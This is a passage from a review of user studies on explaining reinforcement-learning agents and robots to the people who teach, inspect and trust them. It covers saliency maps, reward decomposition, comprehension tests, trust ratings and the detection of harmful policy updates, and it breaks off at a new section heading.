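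Tilt and distance naturally vary by different amounts, so the raw figures mean little. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who care about different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator cares about it and when they don't. Suppose the observed variation in laptop distance is ten times as probable if the person neglected the laptop as if they paid attention to it, and the observed variation in tilt is ten times as probable if they paid attention to the cup as if they neglected it. Together, these observations are ten times as probable if the person neglected only the laptop as if they neglected both or neither, and a hundred times as probable as if they neglected only the cup.

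Irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork, also vary widely, so a language model first removes those that most people would not care about. The robot then names the neglected feature, here the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mainly from the old ones.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and could request up to five more. It usually recovered the true reward faster when it asked about the neglected feature than when it asked about random features. This advantage varied when two features were neglected, and was small when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because movements that satisfied the other three goals often kept the cup low. The simulated people followed the same model of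 attention that the robot used to interpret them, so only a study with real people could show whether the requests work.

In that study, twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand. The researchers told them all four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions: it gave no guidance, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best, or it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where the best and worst available movements differ by 1.

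| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's attempt | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |
| Explanation, but with all demonstrations weighted alike | −0.017 |

The explanation had a small but statistically significant advantage over the other two conditions, which disappeared when the robot gave all demonstrations the same weight. When the researchers applied the special weights in every condition, the remaining differences were no longer significant. So the explanation seems to have helped mainly because the robot could interpret the demonstrations according to what the person was attending to. It had much less effect on how people handled the named feature. On average, they kept the arm hardly any further from the laptop than without guidance (0.380 against 0.378 on the paper's scale).

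People became less careful about the other features. When the robot asked about its distance from a person, the participants' average distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance, and the tilt of the mug varied 1.9 times as much. This was partly because the instructions told people to focus only on what the robot did not understand. But a robot that weighted all demonstrations equally could infer from the tilted mugs that spilling coffee is acceptable.

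The explanation was also ambiguous, because it named the feature the robot was uncertain about but not what the robot had learned about it so far. When the feature was distance to the laptop, some participants thought the robot needed to see a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Others stayed as far away as possible.

When participants watched the robot's attempt, they often misidentified the feature it had neglected. Even so, five people preferred watching the attempt, five preferred the explanation, and two preferred no guidance. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the detection step makes a mistake.

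### Showing teachers what the agent would do

Watching the agent worked better in an earlier, simpler experiment. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid. In each round, participants gave five demonstrations from starting cells of their choice. One group then watched five examples of what the robot would now do, in which it succeeded about as often as it did overall. The other group saw no examples until the end of the study. Both groups saw a score, the percentage of cells from which the robot would reach a goal.

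Everyone who saw the examples eventually brought the robot to 100%. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. Teaching efficiency, the score divided by the number of demonstrations, was significantly higher in the group that saw examples. That group also predicted the robot's behaviour better, both after the first round and at the end.

| Correct predictions out of five | Without examples | With examples |
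|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, at the end | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Goal reached, after the first round | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Goal reached, at the end | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The figures for goals exclude six participants because of a data error. Despite their better predictions, people who saw examples did not report understanding the robot better or finding the task less demanding. They were also no more certain of their predictions overall.

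The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the examples, because the other group never saw the robot act while teaching it, whereas in most interactive training people watch the agent. The score also counted a run as a success if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated. Participants were supposed to teach the robot to prefer one goal when it was close enough, so a robot could score 100% without learning that rule.

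The tasks plausibly explain the difference between the two experiments. On the grid, a robot that gets stuck on the left needs a demonstration from the left, so the teacher can see from the failure what to do. A single movement of a robot arm involves four goals at once, so the teacher has to guess which one caused the problem. The choice of examples also mattered in earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, which Gu and colleagues describe. Examples improved teaching only if they showed how far the robot's skill extended. Examples from places that people had already taught, or had chosen themselves, made no significant difference.

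### Displays that change how people give feedback

People can give an agent more feedback without giving it better feedback. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet. One group saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, another saw a chart of the lines it had cleared in each game, and a third saw neither.

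| Display | Feedback relative to no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 927 |
| Performance | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times | 645 |

Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback. The agents' final performance did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the uncertainty chart did harm, but nearly four times as much feedback brought no detectable benefit.

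The way the researchers calculated uncertainty may explain this. The bar showed how different the current situation was from the three most similar ones in which the agent had already received feedback. Any button press therefore lowered it, even if the rating was wrong. Li and colleagues suspected that trainers had begun pressing buttons just to shrink the bar. To test whether this could explain the result, they took the records of trainers who had seen no display and added random ratings to a quarter of the unrated moves. Agents trained on these altered records played about as badly as those trained with the uncertainty chart. This makes the suspicion plausible, though other kinds of poor feedback might have the same effect.

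A performance chart rewards trainers for improving the agent but doesn't show them how to do it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) compared this kind of feedback with more specific help in a study where 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. A language model analysed what the teachers said they were trying to teach and pointed out where this did not fit how the robot learns. This help significantly outperformed both feedback on the robot's performance and no feedback. Because it concerned the teacher's plan, the result suggests that some poor teaching comes from misunderstanding how the robot learns, as well as what it has learned so far.

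People also adjust their feedback to how competent a robot looks. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed shapes in holes of the same colour. Without correction, a weak version of the robot would have succeeded in 25% of 64 attempts and a strong version in 75%. The researchers falsely told participants that the robot was learning from them.

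People failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the strong robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the strong robot and miss more of its mistakes. People also interfered with 9.8% of the strong robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the weak robot's. Fatigue from correcting the weak robot so often is unlikely to explain the missed corrections, because people missed more in the first half of the experiment than in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly found that people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved before.

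Some of the robots exaggerated their movements to show early which hole they were heading for, but this did not make people's corrections significantly more accurate. With only ten people in each combination of skill and movement style, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, making an agent's intention easier to see does not guarantee better feedback. People who give better feedback may also still be unable to tell whether it helped, a separate problem that *Assessing Policy Updates* examines in a trust experiment.

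### Explanation or attention?

Much of the measured benefit could come from directing people's attention rather than from the explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot both stated its uncertainty and told people to focus on the named feature. The study had no condition in which the robot only said "focus on the laptop." That instruction might have worked just as well, and the special weights would have been equally justified.

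In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot arm that guided its teachers without explaining its choices. The 26 participants used a joystick to show the arm how to push a cube around an obstacle. They first chose their own starting positions, then gave ten demonstrations from positions the robot chose, and finally chose for themselves again. For half of the participants, the robot began with easy positions near the goal and moved to harder ones. For the others, it chose positions where its value estimates were most uncertain.

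The easy-to-hard order took people less than half as long and led to fewer failed attempts (a median of 5, compared with 11), though they did not rate the work as less demanding. Eight of the 13 people in this group noticed the pattern, and seven said they adopted it when they chose positions themselves. Only one of the 13 in the other group worked out that the robot's requests were based on its uncertainty. People can therefore learn to teach better from unexplained requests, but it helps if they can guess the reason. Requests based on the agent's uncertainty may need an explanation because the pattern is hard to see.

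The effect on the robot is harder to judge because the two groups' robots also used different learning methods. After the guided round, the demonstrations that people chose themselves produced a median success rate of 90% in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other. But when both methods used the same expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard method reached 100% on this task and the other only about 40%, so much of the gap may come from the algorithm rather than better teaching.

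*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) comes closest to separating what an agent says from when it says it. Thirty people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red in the first, blue in the second and green in either. Teachers tend to keep placing typical red and blue cards, even if the learner hasn't ruled out a rule about shape.

After each card, the learner stated how sure it was about some part of the rule. One version also estimated what the teacher thought the learner knew. When the teacher's choices suggested a false belief, this version addressed that belief, for example by saying that the teacher seemed to want it to know that the rule was about colour, but that shape was still possible. A second version made two ordinary statements of confidence at those moments, and a third made two such statements at random times.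 The researchers measured how much the teacher's next card narrowed down the possible rules, relative to the best card available.

Both the content and the timing of the learner's statements affected the teaching. After two-part statements, teachers chose more informative cards if the learner had addressed their false belief than if it had only made two statements about its confidence. After single statements, which were of the same type in all three versions, teachers did better with the two versions that adapted to their behaviour than with the random one. Statements about confidence also drew attention to parts of the rule, so the first result suggests that correcting a false belief helps beyond directing attention. This is not conclusive, because the versions could also differ in which part of the rule they mentioned, and the benefit could have come from directing attention to a more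 useful part.

Teachers needed somewhat fewer cards with the learner that corrected false beliefs, but the overall difference between the three learners was not statistically significant. Teaching sessions were no shorter, and teachers were no more confident that the learner had understood. They rated its feedback as more useful, but many wrote that the three learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart.

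## Comprehension tests: what observers learn from an agent's explanations

People who watched a simulated robot's attempts while teaching it were better at predicting its behaviour, but did not feel that they understood it better. Researchers study such gaps between actual and perceived understanding directly with comprehension tests, in which they show people an explanation of a trained agent and then ask them a question with a known answer.

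### One scene, explained in several ways

Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pacman reaches a junction and goes right, toward an energy pill with a ghost just beyond it, instead of left, toward a row of dots. Eating the pill lets Ms. Pacman eat ghosts for a short time, but she loses a life if she touches a ghost before eating it.

A program can compute a *saliency map* of this decision by blurring or hiding one region of the image at a time and recording how much the agent's output changes. If hiding the ghost lowers the Q-value of going right from 6.0 to 3.5, and hiding a distant dot lowers it only to 5.9, the ghost appears bright on the map and the dot appears dark. The map does not show whether the ghost matters as a danger or as prey.

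*Reward decomposition* does show this. The designer splits the reward by source, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source c. The ordinary Q-value is their sum,

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

and the agent still chooses the action with the highest total. At the junction, the values might be:

| Action | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Lost lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 7 | −2 | 6 |
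| Left | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The agent accepts a higher risk of losing a life because it expects to eat the ghost.

A *policy summary* shows clips from many games instead of explaining one decision. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks the states where the best and worst Q-values differ most. If a ghost is chasing Ms. Pacman down a corridor, running away might be worth 5 and turning back −10. That difference is 15, compared with only 2 at the junction, so the summary would include the chase and leave out the junction. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act alike in the most important states can have similar summaries even if one is much better overall.

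*Causal explanations* answer "why" and "why not" questions by tracing how actions lead to reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and a program then learns the strength of each link during training. In its example from the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent builds a supply depot instead of barracks. The program compares the one depot the agent has with the three it would need for barracks to be the better choice. It then generates the explanation that having more depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. A *counterfactual explanation* gives only the change that would have led to a different action. For example, if the ghost had been further from the pill, the agent would have gone left.

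*Forecasts* show when the agent expects its rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-value of 0.81 could mean a certain reward of 1 in two steps or an 81% chance of the same reward now. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) separates such cases by modifying the agent to predict each of its next N rewards individually. At the junction, the forecast might show a reward for the pill after two steps and another for the ghost after six. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits forecasts by reward source as well as by time.

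All of these methods let the designer decide what people see, whereas Amitai, Amir and Avni's *ASQ-IT* (2025) lets users decide. They choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between. A program translates the request into a logical formula and searches recorded games for stretches that satisfy it. Someone who suspects that the agent takes too many risks could ask for clips that start near a pill and a ghost and end with a lost life. An expert first has to define conditions such as "near a ghost". In a usability test with a driving simulator, people with no training in logic matched queries to clips or descriptions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions.

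### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

The most direct comparison of different kinds of explanation is Towers, Du and colleagues' *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- *Eat dots*: 1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 for each pill or ghost.
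- *Survive*: 0.5 for each time step alive.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people then saw scenes from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per kind. The first kind was a video from the agent's training that began in a similar situation. The others were a forecast of the next 40 rewards, a sentence naming the agent's next action, and a saliency map. The table also shows how often people were right when they called themselves confident or very confident, and how they rated their own understanding from 1 to 5.

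| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only the video gave accuracy clearly above 25% for every goal, ranging from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that ate pills and ghosts. Even with the video, only 11 people identified all four goals. Accuracy with the sentence and the saliency map was close enough to 25% that guessing could explain it.

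People who saw the forecast did better than guessing only because of one goal. They recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

The sentence may also have helped people identify one goal, survival, which they got right 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about these sentences, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that goal even if the sentences were uninformative.

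With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks may disagree about which parts of the maze matter for a given goal. If so, a map can lead people to infer the wrong goal.

People who watched the video may have named the agent's goal without understanding how it decides, since seeing it chase ghosts is enough to identify the goal. The question also suited explanations that look ahead, whereas the saliency map and the sentence concern only the next action. The team had developed both of the more successful methods itself, so an independent replication would be useful. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers used no attention checks after the introduction.

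### Feeling informed

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Across the four kinds of explanation, people were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. The video was the exception, with accuracy rising from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding five "very unconfident" answers. With the sentence explanation, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

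People's sense of how well they understood the agent was no better a guide to their accuracy. They rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They rated the forecast lowest, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. Someone choosing between these methods by questionnaire would probably discard the forecast and keep the sentence.

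Other experiments have found similar gaps. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model wrote summaries of agents that unlock doors in a grid world. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS videos. The participants then matched a summary to a video of the right agent, and neither kind of summary led to significantly better results on any of the three questions. On one question, those who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

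The gap between confidence and accuracy also appears when language models explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and adding the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

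Gyevnar and Towers argued in January 2025, before the Ms. Pacman results, that ratings alone cannot show whether an explanation works. Ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it, which makes them hard to reproduce. Explanations are also usually meant to help somebody do something, so they want researchers to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. Researchers must first decide who the explanation is for, since one that helps a researcher find a fault may not help a customer decide when to trust the agent.

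They would still collect ratings alongside the tests, because an explanation that leaves people confidently wrong may be worse than none. User studies of any kind remain uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included one.

### Finding out why an agent failed

Explanations can produce large gains when people have to diagnose a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to make coffee. The recipes were deliberately odd (one ingredient was lava) so that participants couldn't work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object from four options and what had happened to it from another four, so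 a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. For 37 of them, each snapshot also came with a picture of what the robot had expected to see. To produce this picture, the program predicts the scene that would follow the action the robot should have taken. A second model, trained on the robot's experience in reverse order, then works back from that scene to the one in which the robot would have taken that action.

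| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected scene | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People with the extra pictures took no longer, found the task less demanding, and reported more satisfaction and trust. On average, then, both their test results and their own ratings were better. The paper does not report whether the most satisfied individuals were also the most accurate.

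The task suited the explanation unusually well. The researchers had trained each robot in a single room that never changed, so that any change would confuse it. The pictures of what the robot expected therefore probably resembled the original room, and people could find the fault by comparing two images. A photograph of the original room might have worked just as well. A robot trained in thousands of different rooms would not have one expected layout to show.

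Amitai and colleagues tested ASQ-IT on a less obvious fault. Their simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it, then investigated, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching HIGHLIGHTS videos. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant they had identified the exact trigger.

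| Method | Score before investigating | Score after | Found exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

This is weak evidence about accuracy. The ASQ-IT group started lower and had more room to improve, and the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. The scoring may also have exaggerated the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline. Before investigating, students could score 2 by listing the exact trigger among several guesses, but afterwards they had to choose one, which changed the scores of three of the five.

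The students' methods are more informative. ASQ-IT users could test a guess by asking for clips that showed the whole suspected trigger or only part of it. One student asked for clips of the car above another car in any lane, to check whether the lane mattered. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their original guess, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and four said they had difficulty confirming or rejecting their ideas. One of the paper's authors sat with every participant, which may have encouraged some of this exploration.

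### Predicting actions and spotting unsafe agents

In an early study of causal explanations by Madumal and colleagues, 120 participants watched agents play StarCraft II, received explanations, and predicted what the agents would do. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who saw causal explanations predicted significantly better and were significantly more satisfied than those who saw other kinds of explanation, but their trust was not significantly higher.

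Combining explanations can help because each reveals different things. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game, with its decisions explained with saliency maps, reward decomposition, both or neither. The participants then described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

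The agent in this game expected large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, a fault that its play did not reveal. Eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the decomposed rewards. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice a different pattern, the agent's change of tactics when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned it, 10 had seen the maps. People's descriptions of the agent were a better sign of learning than their predictions of its next move, which varied greatly in accuracy from one situation to another and did not improve over time in any group.

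In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognize an unsafe agent. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take bad actions. xSRL draws the policy as a graph, in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow is an action. Each node also shows two Q-values, one for the task reward and one for the risk of an accident. Each of the 270 participants saw one of three explanations: the full graph, the graph without these values, or the values alone for a few risky moments. The agent had one of three versions of the safety mechanism, with 30 people in each combination of explanation and mechanism.

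When asked which of two agents was safer, 81% of people with the full graph chose correctly, compared with 84% of those with the plain graph and 70% of those with the values alone. Adding the values to the graph did not help people find the safer agent. On questions about what an unprotected agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed, people with either graph scored 60.4%, while those with the values alone scored 48.1%.

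For protected agents, participants scored 77.4% with the full graph and 73.7% with the plain graph. The 73.7% figure is doubtful because the paper's results for the three safety mechanisms average only 64.5%. It is also unclear how much people learned from the explanations, because the study had no group without an explanation and everyone had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded.

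### Why the results differ

These studies asked different questions and made different comparisons, so their results do not contradict each other.

| Study | Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals does the agent have? | Guessing (25%) | 22.5% to 53.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | What changed in the room? | Video and snapshots alone | 64.9% against 26.5% |
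| Amitai and colleagues | What triggers the fault? | HIGHLIGHTS | 4 of 8 against 1 of 5 |
| Madumal and colleagues | What will the agent do? | Other explanations | Significantly better |
| Anderson and colleagues | How does the agent decide? | No explanation | Better only with both kinds |
| Shefin and colleagues | Which agent is safer? | Graph without risk values | 81% against 84% |

The largest gains came when the explanation contained most of the answer. Singh and colleagues' participants could compare the expected scene with the real one. In Ms. Pacman, a negative forecast identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, and a video showed what the agent was pursuing. With a saliency map, the viewer still has to work out why an agent with a particular goal would be sensitive to the highlighted parts of the image. Most people apparently cannot do this reliably. In *Transparency and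 Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps were no better than ordinary screenshots at helping people predict a Pac-Man agent's behavior.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of explaining a team of agents. Its own explanations included which tasks depended on other agents and which were uncertain, while the baseline described each agent separately. People answered questions about the team better with the fuller explanations and rated them more highly.

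Gains from an explanation are easier to interpret when a study also tests people who saw the agent's behaviour without one, as Singh's and Anderson's studies did. If an explanation only beats another explanation, both may be useless. If people only beat random guessing, they may be relying on what they know from the scene or the game itself. Towers and colleagues had no group without an explanation, but their sentence describing the agent's next action comes close, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest such a description as a possible baseline. People did no better with saliency maps than with that sentence.

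### Explanations that are wrong about the agent

A person can fully understand an explanation and still be wrong about the agent if the explanation does not reflect how the agent chooses its actions. For example, saliency maps of Pong agents look sensible even when the agents rely on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such interpretations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall can destroy many bricks from behind. A saliency map of their agent lit up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them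 right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The map depended on where the tunnel was, so it did not show that the agent had a general idea of tunnels.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the researchers measured 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the maps. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter, as one would expect if the agent was watching for danger. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the brightness hardly changed.

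The displayed score was also bright on the map, often as bright as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. The agent collected different amounts of reward under each change, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map varied over time in almost the same way as before. The map had correctly shown that the score affected the agent, but not how the agent used it.

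Researchers had rarely checked their interpretations in this way. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by experiment. Their own experiments used one learning algorithm and two games, so the results cannot show how often saliency maps mislead. A more general reason for caution is that blurring or masking part of the screen creates images that never occur in the game, and an agent's reaction to them may be a poor guide to its normal play.

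Later work has studied saliency maps more systematically by tracking agents' attention during training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 analysis of Atari agents whose saliency maps became more like human gaze as they learned, and this similarity correlated with better play. Such measurements make the maps easier to compare, but an agent that looks where people look may not use what it sees as people do.

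Other explanations can be unfaithful too. Six researchers checked the language-model summaries in *SySLLM* against videos of the agents and endorsed about 82% of the points, counting partial agreement as half. None of the researchers who reviewed one summary accepted its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. ASQ-IT avoids this problem because its clips are recordings of what the agent did, though users can still misjudge why the agent did it.

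An explanation can score well on comprehension but poorly on faithfulness, as the graphs in xSRL did. People using these graphs correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about protected agents, but the graphs predicted only 32% to 34% of those agents' actions.

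## Trust experiments: ratings, reliance and the detection of bad updates

Someone who understands how an agent behaves still has to decide whether to let it act. Researchers usually study that decision with questionnaires. According to Gyevnar and Towers, studies that test explanations of reinforcement learning on people commonly rely on such self-reported ratings.

### What a trust rating measures

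In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) used diagrams to explain an agent that plays MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, to eight people with long experience of such games. Arrows in the diagrams show how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another. For example, arrows lead from the agent's barracks to its ranged units and on to the enemy's heavy units, which suggests that the agent builds barracks to produce units that can destroy heavy ones.

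The players agreed that the agent would act as the explanations suggested (4.38 out of 5), that they could anticipate its next moves (4.00), and that the explanations were consistent with its strategies (4.75). These ratings don't measure whether the agent plays well, so a clear explanation of a losing strategy could get the highest scores. The players also predicted what would happen next. They got 8 of 8 answers right when they had the diagrams, and 4 of 8 when they had a list of influential features and could look back at earlier states. This is promising, but Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory because it is so small.

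One player was puzzled by two arrows indicating that the agent's heavy and ranged units each reduced the number of the other. The experimenter explained that this was a trade-off, and the player accepted the explanation as valid. But the same two arrows disappeared from the diagram of the agent's overall strategy when the researchers required stronger statistical evidence. People can trust a good explanation even when the evidence for it is fairly weak.

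In Qian, Guo and Zhao's *ReShap* (2026), 50 people worked out which action a decision tree imitating a Ms. Pacman agent would take in four situations. They then rated their trust from 1 (they would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (they would fully rely on them). The paper charts the ratings but doesn't state an average or compare them with ratings of another agent, so they offer little support for its conclusion that the method preserves trust. The tree's branches also test numbers from a neural network that have no known meaning in the game, so someone can follow the branches perfectly without learning whether the agent plays well.

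Explanations can raise trust ratings even when an agent fails. In the coffee-making experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who saw pictures of what the robots had expected reported significantly more trust, although every robot failed or performed poorly. The questionnaire asked about "the tool", which some participants could have taken to mean either the robots or the tool that produced the pictures. Trust in the robots would have been misplaced, but trust in the tool that produced the pictures would have been reasonable, because the pictures helped participants find the faults.

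A higher rating is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Suppose one robot cleans nine rooms out of ten, another cleans five, and people rate both 3 out of 5. An explanation that raises both ratings to 4 does not help people choose between the robots. An explanation that raises the better robot's rating to 4 and lowers the other's to 2 is more useful, although the average rating stays the same. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) accordingly recommends showing people who trust a robot too much when it may fail, and showing people who trust it too little what it can do. Neither *CausalXRL* nor *ReShap* varied how good the agent was in its user study, so neither could detect such an effect.

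### Judging whether feedback helped

People who train an agent have to reassess it repeatedly, because their feedback can make it worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested whether people notice when this happens. Its 280 participants corrected an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. Each blue ball added 4 points and each green ball 2, while red balls subtracted 2, lava 3 and each step 0.1. Participants learned these values and played three practice games, so they had a good idea of how the agent should play.

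In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play one board and replaced any action they disagreed with. A program then chose the policy that agreed most often with the participant's corrections so far. The researchers had trained the candidate policies in advance with different priorities, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava. The agent therefore did not learn from the corrections in the usual sense, but as in real training, a policy that fitted them could still play worse overall.

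The researchers warned participants that updates could do harm, then showed the change in one of four ways.

| Display | What people saw after an update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same board | Old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
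| Greatest contrast | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

People who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the update. In the group without a demonstration, the program adopted every update automatically. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the better average score across the 18 boards.

In the group without a choice, updates improved this average in 65% of comparisons. Someone who accepted every update without looking at the agent would therefore be right about 65% of the time, but wrong about every harmful update. The results for harmful updates are especially important because an overall accuracy of 65% doesn't show that someone can detect harm.

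When an update did not improve the agent, 72.7% of judgements were correct after the greatest-contrast display, compared with 42.0% after a replay of the same board. People who saw the replay therefore accepted 58% of these updates. The reported test statistic implies about 70 to 80 such judgements in each group, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

People who become more suspicious might also reject helpful updates. If 65% of updates help, people who see the replay have to accept more than 77% of the helpful ones to do better than accepting every update. For people who see the greatest-contrast display, the threshold is 61%. The greatest-contrast group also recognized helpful updates slightly better than the replay group, and its overall accuracy was significantly higher than accepting every update would give.

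The replay was best for judging the update on the corrected board. With it, people recognized 89.8% of helpful updates there, compared with 77.7% with the greatest-contrast display. But their overall accuracy on that board was still not significantly higher than that of accepting every update, which was right 74% of the time.

The greatest-contrast display used the true scoring rule to find the right board, but designers often don't have that rule. If they do, a program could use it to reject harmful updates without asking anyone. An earlier method, in *I Don't Think So*, uses the agents' own Q-values instead. One agent plays while the program checks what the other would do. When they disagree, the program lets the other agent continue separately for a few steps. It then shows people the disagreements that lead to states of very different value. In a user study, these clips helped people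 identify the better of two agents significantly more often than separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries did. However, Q-values are estimates, so the program may miss an important difference if both agents overrate a bad position.

The board with the greatest contrast can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the last, the average score rises, but the display shows only the loss.

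### Delegation and satisfaction

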